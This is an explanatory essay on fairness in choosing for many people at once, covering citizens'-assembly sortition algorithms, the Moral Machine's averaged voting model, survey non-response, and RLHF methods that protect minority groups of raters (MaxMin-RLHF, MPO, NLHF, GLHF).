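Organisers of citizens' assemblies invite thousands of randomly chosen people and then draw the panel from those who volunteer. Because some groups volunteer less often than others, organisers set quotas. For example, a panel of 40 may have to include 19 to 21 women, and organisers usually set similar limits for age, education and other traits.

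Quotas that make a panel match the population conflict with giving every volunteer an equal chance of selection when some groups volunteer at higher rates than others. Suppose 100 people volunteer for a panel of ten, and 80 of them are graduates. If half the town's residents are graduates, the panel needs five graduates and five others. However the organisers draw the panel, the average chance of selection is 5/80, or 6.25%, for graduates and 5/20, or 25%, for the others.

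When there are several quotas, a volunteer's chance of being picked also depends on the selection algorithm. Older algorithms add one person at a time, avoiding people who seem likely to make a quota impossible to meet later. Flanigan and colleagues studied one of these, which they call LEGACY, and found that it almost never picked some volunteers, typically those with many traits that were overrepresented among the volunteers.

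Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, applies leximin to the chances of selection, so it first makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow. Listing every possible panel would take too long, so the algorithm starts with a few and computes the fairest lottery over them. It then finds the panel that would improve the lottery most, adds it, and recomputes the lottery. It repeats this until no new panel would help, and the organisers then draw one panel from the final lottery.

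The researchers compared the two algorithms on data from ten assemblies. Four of them were:

| Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 312 | 35 | 11.2% | At most 0.32% | 6.7% |
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | At most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | At most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | At most 14.9% | 20.0% |

Across all ten, the lowest chance of selection that LEXIMIN gave anyone was 26% to 65% of the average. Flanigan and colleagues estimate that people whom LEGACY rarely picks would have to volunteer about 100 times as often as the average person to make up for it, which is impossible when the average person accepts 2% to 5% of the time.

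Unequal chances give volunteers a reason to lie. In the example, a graduate who hides her degree raises her chance from 6.25% to about 24%. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) discusses an alternative, Minimax, which makes the highest chance as low as the quotas allow. This should reduce the gain from lying when the quotas leave room to adjust the chances, but in the example they leave none. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) instead makes the draw as random as possible. Every panel that meets the quotas is then equally likely, so organisers have to justify only the quotas.

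Quotas on single traits can still miss people who combine several. A panel may have enough women and enough people on low incomes but no women on low incomes. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2024) mentions quotas on combinations as an option, but seven yes-or-no traits have 128 combinations, far more than the seats on a panel of 40. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) warns that older algorithms may give everyone with a certain combination a very low chance of selection. LEXIMIN may not help much, because in the one assembly where Flanigan and colleagues checked, it represented groups defined by a few traits about as accurately as LEGACY did.

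All these methods give seats only to volunteers. Quotas, like weighting, rely on the assumption that the volunteers in a group resemble those who don't volunteer. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, expresses doubt that quotas make up for an unrepresentative set of volunteers. Some members also leave after the draw, and *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose their replacements.

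### How well a panel serves everyone else

In the metric model, giving all n people the same chance of a seat on a panel of k keeps the expected total distance to at most 3 − 2k/n times the minimum, or 2.98 times for ten seats and 1,000 people. Caragiannis and colleagues show that a fixed panel of ten, such as one the mayor appoints, can't guarantee a factor below about 4.88. In the worst case, the panel members are about three miles from both A and B but very slightly closer to A, while everyone else is almost five miles from A and one mile from B. A fixed panel would have to include at least a quarter of the population to guarantee a factor of 3.

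The proof of the first bound also shows what non-response can cost. Let C be the total distance from all n people to the best option, b. By the triangle inequality, the total distance to the panel's choice is at most

C + 2 × (n − k)/k × (the panel members' total distance to b).

With equal chances, the panel members' total distance to b averages kC/n, which gives the factor 3 − 2k/n. Now suppose that only a share r of the population is willing to serve, and that these people have equal chances. The average can then be as high as kC/(rn), and the factor becomes

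1 + 2(n − k)/(rn).

For a small panel in a large town, this bound is about 5 if half the people are willing to serve and about 68 if 3% are. The loss can come close to the bound. If the willing 3% live halfway between A and B and very slightly prefer A, while everyone else lives at B, the panel picks A and the total distance is about 66 times what it would have been with B. Quotas can't prevent this, because nobody who lives at B is willing to serve.

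A panel can also be judged by how similar its members are to the people it represents. According to Caragiannis and colleagues, a 2022 paper by Ebadian and co-authors measures each person's distance to the q-th closest panel member and adds up these distances. If q is more than half the panel size, a uniform random draw keeps the expected sum within a constant factor of the lowest possible. With two distant groups and q = 1, a panel with one member from each would serve everybody perfectly, but a random panel sometimes misses one group entirely. When q is more than half the panel size, no panel can serve both groups well, so even the best panel has a high sum. Staying within a constant factor of that sum doesn't guarantee that a minority gets a seat.

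Fair Greedy Capture consistently did better than a uniform draw in tests on real data by Caragiannis and colleagues. But it relies on data about how similar people are, so an organiser can't apply it to people who are missing from that data. A uniform draw needs no information about the population, as *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025) points out.

### A voting system learned from website visitors

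The Moral Machine is a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each session shows 13 accidents, each with two possible outcomes. Passengers may die in one outcome and pedestrians in the other, and the victims differ in number, age, sex, fitness and social status. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by over 2.3 million people.

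Noothigattu and colleagues used data from the site to build a system that could make such choices on society's behalf. Their data contained 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors, about 14 each. They described each outcome by a list of 23 numbers, x, such as how many girls or male athletes would die, and gave each visitor a list of weights, β. In their model, a visitor picks outcome x over outcome z with probability

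Φ(β · (x − z)),

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For each visitor, they found the weights that made her actual choices most probable. They then averaged the weights of all the visitors and had the system pick the outcome with the highest score under the average. They proved that plurality, Borda, Copeland and most other common rules would pick the same outcome from the averaged model, apart from ties.

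A test compared the system's choices with the Borda winners computed from the visitors' separate models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two possible outcomes and 95.1% of cases with ten. This is good evidence that the average summarises the visitors' models well, but it is not evidence that the visitors represent other people.

The visitors were people who found the site and chose to play. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents in the data of Awad and colleagues, the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125. If the countries with the fewest and most respondents had equal populations, each answer from the smaller sample would need about 4,400 times the weight of one from the larger. Only 492,921 people filled in the optional survey about age, income and other traits, so weighting by those traits would rely on about a fifth of the visitors. Awad and colleagues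 found that none of the six traits they examined reversed the direction of any preference. This suggests that reweighting the visitors would change the estimated strength of the preferences more than their direction, but it isn't evidence about people who never visited.

Noothigattu and colleagues discuss three limitations: careless or poorly informed visitors, too few comparisons per person, and a debatable choice of features. They don't include the makeup of the visitor group among these limitations. They expect averaging to cancel much of the noise from careless answers, which is plausible, but it would not remove a difference between the visitors' preferences and everyone else's.

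Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, object to the averaging itself. They consider a majority and a minority, each with one list of weights that everyone in the group shares, and treat each list as an arrow of length 1. The average points somewhere between the two arrows. When outcomes vary equally in all directions, the minority gets its way in a fraction of the disputed cases equal to

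(angle between the majority's arrow and the average) / (angle between the two groups' arrows).

If a minority makes up 30% of the population and the arrows representing the two groups' preferences are at right angles, averaging lets the minority win about 26% of disputes between the groups. If the angle is 150 degrees, it wins only about 13%, so the minority loses influence as the disagreement grows. Non-response reduces its influence further. With the arrows at right angles, a 30% minority that answers half as often as the majority makes up about 18% of the sample and wins about 13% of disputes. A simple majority vote on each dispute would give the minority nothing, so averaging is unfair only compared with a proportional standard.

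The minority does worse if people answer strategically. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average matches its own true weights. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any pure-strategy equilibrium, where neither group randomizes its report or can gain by changing it.

Other critics found that the questions left out an answer that most people wanted to give. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed 2,352 people from roughly representative samples in the United States and Britain. When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, but 97.9% chose to treat both equally when that was an option. In another study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that ignores age, sex and status to one that considers them.

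The forced choices in the representative samples closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results, so self-selection probably didn't cause the apparent preference for saving women. A better explanation is that visitors had no option to treat people equally, which reweighting their answers couldn't have fixed. However, the Moral Machine inferred preferences from choices between particular accidents, while Bigman and Gray asked people directly how to program the car. People may endorse a policy of equal treatment that they wouldn't follow in a particular case.

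*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises the step from describing people's preferences to automating decisions. According to Awad, the original experiment was only meant to be descriptive. Even a perfect sample would not settle whether a car should do what most people prefer.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to try harder to reach the missing groups. If a 10% group answers half as often as others, the council can send its members twice as many letters per head. They will then make up 10% of the answers, and 29 answers will again be enough. The council can also visit people at home, pay them for their time, or offer childcare. But it has to know in advance which groups rarely answer. Extra letters also mostly bring in more of the people who were willing to answer anyway, so they don't help if nobody in the group is willing.

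The council could instead guess the absent group's preferences. Suppose that only park lovers answer, and the clerk adds a housing row to the uncertainty set by hand. With Carla's original values of 1, 4 and 9, the lowest totals are 14, 15 and 11, and Mixed wins. But if the clerk assumes that housing lovers would get nothing from Mixed, and writes 1, 0 and 9, Mixed's lowest total falls to 11 and Park wins. The outcome therefore depends on the clerk's guess about what housing lovers think of Mixed. An average would be less sensitive to the added row, but the clerk would also have to guess the group's size. Asking an organisation that works with the group is better than guessing, if the council can check whether the group's members agree with it.

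Another approach is to assume nothing about what the missing people want and calculate how much their answers could change the result. Suppose the council invites people like Carla, 80% of them answer, and half of those who answer love parks. The share of everyone invited who love parks is 40% if none of the missing people do, and 60% if they all do. Both are above 31.25%, so Park has the highest expected total either way. If only 3% answer, the share could be anywhere from 1.5% to 98.5%, so the council can't tell whether Park has the highest expected total.

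The council can narrow that range by assuming that the missing people aren't too different from those who answered. If the share of park lovers among the missing people differs by at most 15 percentage points, the overall share is at least 35% and Park still wins. If it could differ by 20 points, the overall share might be as low as 31%, and Park might not win. The answers can't show which limit is right, but publishing the point at which the decision would change is still useful because residents can then argue about a specific number.

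Under maximin, widening the set without limit can defeat its purpose, which is to allow for what missing people might want. If Carla doesn't answer and the council allows her utility for each option to be anything from 0 to 10, her worst value is 0 for all three. The lowest totals are then 13 for Park, 11 for Mixed and 10 for Housing. These are Ana's and Ben's utilities added together, so Carla's possible preferences have no effect on the choice.

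Somebody has to decide which groups count before a council can target letters, set quotas or write hypothetical rows. A council that sorts people into renters and owners will notice when renters are missing, but not when night-shift workers are. A council that wants a park could choose categories that make park lovers seem underrepresented. Publishing the categories before the survey makes this harder, and residents could help choose them. But the families who would move into the new flats are not residents yet, so they would have no say in whether they are included.

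## Training language models on ratings from people who disagree

Companies that train chatbots also have to choose for many people at once, and they usually learn only which of two answers each person prefers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two answers to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical reward r. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. They then train the language model to maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. The penalty is a constant κ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. *AI Alignment From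 Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the fitting step as aggregation, since it turns many people's choices into one set of numbers.

### One reward for everybody

Suppose the council trains a chatbot to recommend a use for the vacant lot. A hundred raters compare the three options two at a time, see each pair equally often, and always pick the option they like better. Sixty have Ana's utilities, and the other forty mildly prefer Mixed:

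| | Park | Mixed | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty raters | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Forty raters | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Average utility | 7.6 | 6 | 2 |
| Share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Fitted reward | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |

Park has the highest average utility, and 60% of the raters prefer it to each of the other options. But Mixed gets the highest reward, so the trained chatbot recommends Mixed. The fitted rewards imply that raters pick Mixed over Park 58% of the time, but only 40% of the raters prefer Mixed. Mixed's reward is higher because every rater prefers it to Housing. If the council had left Housing out of the comparisons, Park would have received the higher reward.

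Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a single fitted reward always ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins. This is because, at the best fit, each answer's total predicted wins equal its actual wins. An answer with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against every rival, so it must have won more comparisons.

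Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking still matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. This condition may hold for careless mistakes, but it is less likely to hold when an answer matters far more to some people than to others. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its raters come from high-income families. These raters slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The students who need the grant lose much more than the others gain. Even an unlimited number of comparisons can't always identify the answer with the highest average utility.

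Borda counting also rewards strategic answers. If the sixty raters claimed to prefer Housing to Mixed, Park would win the most comparisons and the chatbot would recommend it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a method, Median-of-MLEs, that approximately removes the incentive to lie.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of one number. A wide distribution suggests that something missing from the data, such as the rater's identity, affects the choices. They tested this on HH-RLHF, an open dataset from Anthropic in which raters picked the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. They checked how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's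 safeguards. The rate was 52.4% for a reward model trained only on helpfulness choices, 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness choices, and 25.1% for one trained on both. Scoring each answer by the 1st percentile of its reward distribution lowered the rate to 13.4%. Accuracy at predicting which answer raters found more helpful fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

This is close to maximin over the possible reasons for a choice. It works well here because a harmful answer scores badly on one of the two standards. When raters differ only in taste, it can favour an answer that nobody dislikes much over one with a higher average score.

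### Maximin over groups of raters

In 2024, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied maximin to groups of raters. They first proved what they call an impossibility result for a single reward model. Let φ be the parameters of the single model, φᵤ those of a model fitted to group u alone, and ηᵤ the group's share of the ratings. Then

‖φ − φᵤ‖ ≥ ε(1 − ηᵤ) / (4D),

where ε measures how far the group's choices differ from other people's and D is a bound on the size of the features that describe an answer. The gap remains even with unlimited data, and the bound is larger for smaller groups. Chakraborty and colleagues derive a similar bound on how much worse the trained language model serves the group than a model trained for that group alone.

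This "impossibility" is less surprising than the word suggests. When two groups want different answers, no shared chatbot can serve both groups as well as a separate chatbot for each would, no matter how many reward models the engineers fit. Separate reward models only let the engineers see the conflict and decide how to resolve it.

To find the groups, the method uses a form of expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. The engineers decide how many groups there are and start with a rough reward model for each. They assign every rater to the group whose model makes her recorded choices most probable, and then refit each model to the choices of the raters assigned to it. They repeat both steps until the results settle. The language model π then solves

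max over π, min over u, of E[rᵤ(answer)] − κ KL(π ‖ π₀),

where rᵤ is group u's reward and π₀ is the original model. In each round of training, the engineers find the group with the lowest expected reward and adjust the language model to raise that reward. For the hundred raters above, maximin over groups selects Mixed, which gives everyone 6.

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. One group, with 80% of the ratings, preferred positive reviews, and the other preferred short ones. A sentiment classifier and a length count generated the ratings. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while maximin training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

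The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing raters from two groups with different instructions. The researchers varied how many raters came from each group and measured how often a single reward model predicted the raters' choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
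| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 10:1, the model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss. The paper's overall accuracy falls from 68.6% to 56.8%, but this figure weights both groups equally. If the test also had ten majority raters for every minority rater, overall accuracy would be about 69%. A developer who tested the reward model on the same mix of people would therefore not notice how poorly it predicts the minority's choices.

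GPT-4 also judged how often each trained language model's answers beat those of the original Tulu2-7B. The win rates for the two groups in each of three datasets were:

| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1% and 45.1% | 54.0% and 46.0% | 56.0% and 45.0% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0% and 52.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 55.9% and 52.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% and 60.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% | 57.8% and 55.6% |

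The 1:1 row is the fairer comparison, since Chakraborty and colleagues describe clustering an even mix of the two groups. Compared with that row, maximin training raised the lower of the two win rates by 0.8 to 5.5 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a sampling error of roughly 7 points, and the improvement is suggestive at best. The evidence that a lopsided pool harms the minority is more convincing because the harm appears in all three datasets and in the reward model's accuracy.

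### Mixing models and hedging against shifts

Comparisons don't fix the zero point of each group's rewards, which is a problem for any rule that depends on which group's reward is lowest. If we subtract 5 from all of the sixty raters' utilities, they become 5, 1 and −5. Their predicted choices don't change, but maximin over the two groups now selects Park instead of Mixed.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, rescale the rewards before comparing them. They start with a separate language model πₖ for each group or objective k and replace k's reward with κ log(πₖ/π₀). Subtracting the penalty from the expected reward then gives −κ KL(π ‖ πₖ), which is zero if the shared model π matches the group's own model and negative otherwise. Maximin therefore minimizes the largest divergence from any group's model. This amounts to minimax regret over groups, with each group's own model as the standard.

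The best shared model has the form

π(answer) ∝ π₁(answer)^λ₁ × π₂(answer)^λ₂ × … × πₖ(answer)^λₖ,

where the weights λ are non-negative and sum to 1. The method only has to find the weights, so it needs no further reinforcement learning. For example, suppose one group's model recommends Park, Mixed and Housing with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the other's with 0.01, 0.29 and 0.70. With equal weights, the combined model recommends Mixed 63% of the time, whereas picking one of the two models at random would recommend it only 29% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities favours answers that both models find acceptable.

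In a test with Qwen 2.5-7B, the objectives were helpful, harmless and humorous answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged how often each trained model beat the original one. The lowest of the three win rates was:

| Method | Weak penalty (κ = 0.1) | Strong penalty (κ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |
| Reward Soups (equal mixture of models) | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |

MPO did best in both columns and used less computation, though with the weak penalty every method did worse than the original model on at least one objective. MPO must also keep several language models in memory. Its rescaling fixes the zero point, but the rescaling is still a convention. A group that chooses more consistently has larger fitted rewards and a more sharply focused model, so it has more influence on the mixture even if it doesn't care more.

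Distributionally robust methods keep people's groups unchanged and allow for errors in the data. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they train for the worst case among distributions close to the observed preferences. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) reviews several versions, including some for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. One reason for using these methods is that human choices are noisy. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that collecting more choices is unlikely to remove this uncertainty.

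*TPO* (2026) allows for simultaneous changes in the groups' shares, the prompts each group writes, and the preferences within each group. The table of a hundred raters illustrates the first kind of change. If a share s of users resemble the sixty, Park's average utility is 4 + 6s, and Mixed's is always 6. A council that thinks the true share is within 20 points of 60% can recommend Park, since Park's worst average is 6.4. If the share could be off by 30 points, Park's worst average falls to 5.8 and Mixed is the better choice. With no limit on the shares, the rule becomes maximin over groups, so the permitted distance from the estimated shares determines how much a group's size counts.

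### What comparisons reveal about average utility

Ordinary RLHF aims for good results on average, but *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that it can fall far short even of that. The paper measures the shortfall by distortion, applied here to the trained model's average utility. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a rater picks A over B with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), where β is the same for everyone and measures how reliably people pick the answer they prefer. With β = 5, a rater picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time, but picks one worth 0.6 over one worth 0.4 only 73% of the time.

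This noise is helpful because it carries information about how strongly people feel. When people always pick their favourite, the worst-case loss can grow with the number of options, but here it has a limit that depends only on β. No method that gets one comparison from each rater can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.5 for β = 5. To see why some loss is unavoidable, suppose β = 5 and 20% of raters value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value that answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The raters then split almost evenly on every pair, so the comparisons hardly distinguish the first answer from the rest, even though its average utility is 0.2 and that of each other answer is 0.08.

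Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the best possible guarantee. It fits no rewards, and instead looks for a lottery over answers that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other lottery. The proof takes only a few lines. Let W be the lottery's average utility and W* the highest that any permitted lottery achieves. Gölz and colleagues show that a lottery's win rate against another is at most

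½ + β(W/4 − ℓW*), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

NLHF's lottery wins at least half the time against the best lottery, so W/4 is at least ℓW*. W*/W is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the limit above.

RLHF does worse. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, its distortion can be about β when β is large, and is at most the square of the limit above. With a constraint on drift, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. This happens when raters mostly compare two answers with a third that the trained model can hardly ever give. The reward model fits those frequent comparisons well but can rank the first two answers in the wrong order, and the language model then has to choose between those two. In this analysis, DPO has the same distortion. The analysis leaves open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the compared answers come from the original model, as they often do.

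The loss may fall unevenly, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* studies which participants or groups bear it. Public chatbot rankings have a similar weakness. Chatbot Arena fits a single Bradley–Terry model to its users' choices, so its top-ranked chatbot may not have the highest average utility.

### How well the groups are known

All the methods that protect groups depend on identifying the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues set the number of groups to two by hand, and their data came from exactly two kinds of simulated rater, so their experiments don't show what happens when the number is wrong. With too few groups, people who disagree share a reward model, and the Borda problem returns within each group. With too many, each reward model is trained on little data, and in the extreme case every rater is a separate group. The wide reward distributions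 of Siththaranjan and colleagues can show that one reward model is not enough, but not how many are needed.

Group membership is uncertain too. The expectation-maximization step placed every rater correctly after four rounds, but those raters were simulated by GPT-4 following clear instructions, and people may be less consistent. Suppose two groups favour opposite answers to each question, and members pick their own group's answer 70% of the time. Even engineers who know this will misplace 30% of raters who answer one question, 16% of those who answer five and 5% of those who answer fifteen. When raters are anonymous and give one comparison each, Gölz and colleagues see no hope of clustering them. In the MPO experiments, Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the categories are known, which they list as a limitation.

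*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) also starts from known groups, but the groups can overlap and the chatbot can give different answers to different users. Its algorithm, GLHF, keeps a lottery over answers for each group and draws each user's answer from a weighted mixture of her groups' lotteries. After each comparison, it updates the lotteries and weights of all the rater's groups. With enough data, it achieves the distortion limit of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the chatbot is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

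Small groups still need a lot of data. The error in the guarantee shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of raters in the group, so for the same guarantee, a group that makes up 1% of raters needs a total sample about ten times as large as a 10% group does. With four answers, six groups and a moderate limit on drift, the bound's constants imply that a group needs more than 2,000 raters before the guarantee rules anything out. Good results are possible with fewer raters but are not guaranteed.

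Engineers can lower a reward estimate when they are unsure of it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a penalty that, when the uncertainty is normally distributed, changes an estimate with mean μ and variance σ² to μ − σ²/(2κ). Combined with maximin over groups, this penalty could make training concentrate on a group only because the engineers know less about it. Suppose two groups have an estimated reward of 0.6, with standard errors of 0.05 and 0.2. With κ = 0.1, their adjusted rewards are about 0.59 and 0.4, so training would concentrate on the second group even though the original estimates were equal.

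### Who gives the ratings

Most of the experiments on groups used simulated raters. One of these was the clearest test of changing the pool of raters, in which the minority's share of the ratings fell from a half to an eleventh. Brodkey and colleagues used real people's ratings, but of coffee rather than chatbot answers, from an open dataset called the Great American Coffee Taste Test, which contains scores for four coffees. They set aside about a tenth of the data to help choose groups, which left 3,369 respondents. They then formed six overlapping groups, one containing everyone and the others based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home.

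The researchers generated one comparison per respondent from the scores and used other respondents' scores to measure the results. They ran a second study in which a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played people of different ages and backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The distortion for the worst-served group averaged:

| Method | Coffee | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
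| GLHF with six groups (coffee) or the selected groups (answers) | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, both methods that pooled everyone's choices left the worst-served group worse off than no training did. They raised average utility across all respondents but lowered it for several groups. The untrained option did much worse in the second study, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong and hardly anyone's favourite. Pooling is therefore riskier when people differ mainly in taste than when they agree about which answers are bad.

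Knowing the groups helped in both studies, but the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at some of the data. A company that picked groups by age and gender might miss a disagreement between beginners and experts, for example. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) also adapt training to differing preferences. The standard method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with those of a batch of other answers, as if all the samples were interchangeable. Their version doesn't depend on the current batch in this way, and they report that it learns faster and reaches higher rewards. Higher rewards are good evidence of better service only if the reward models reflect the preferences of the people who will use the chatbot, including those who never rated an answer.
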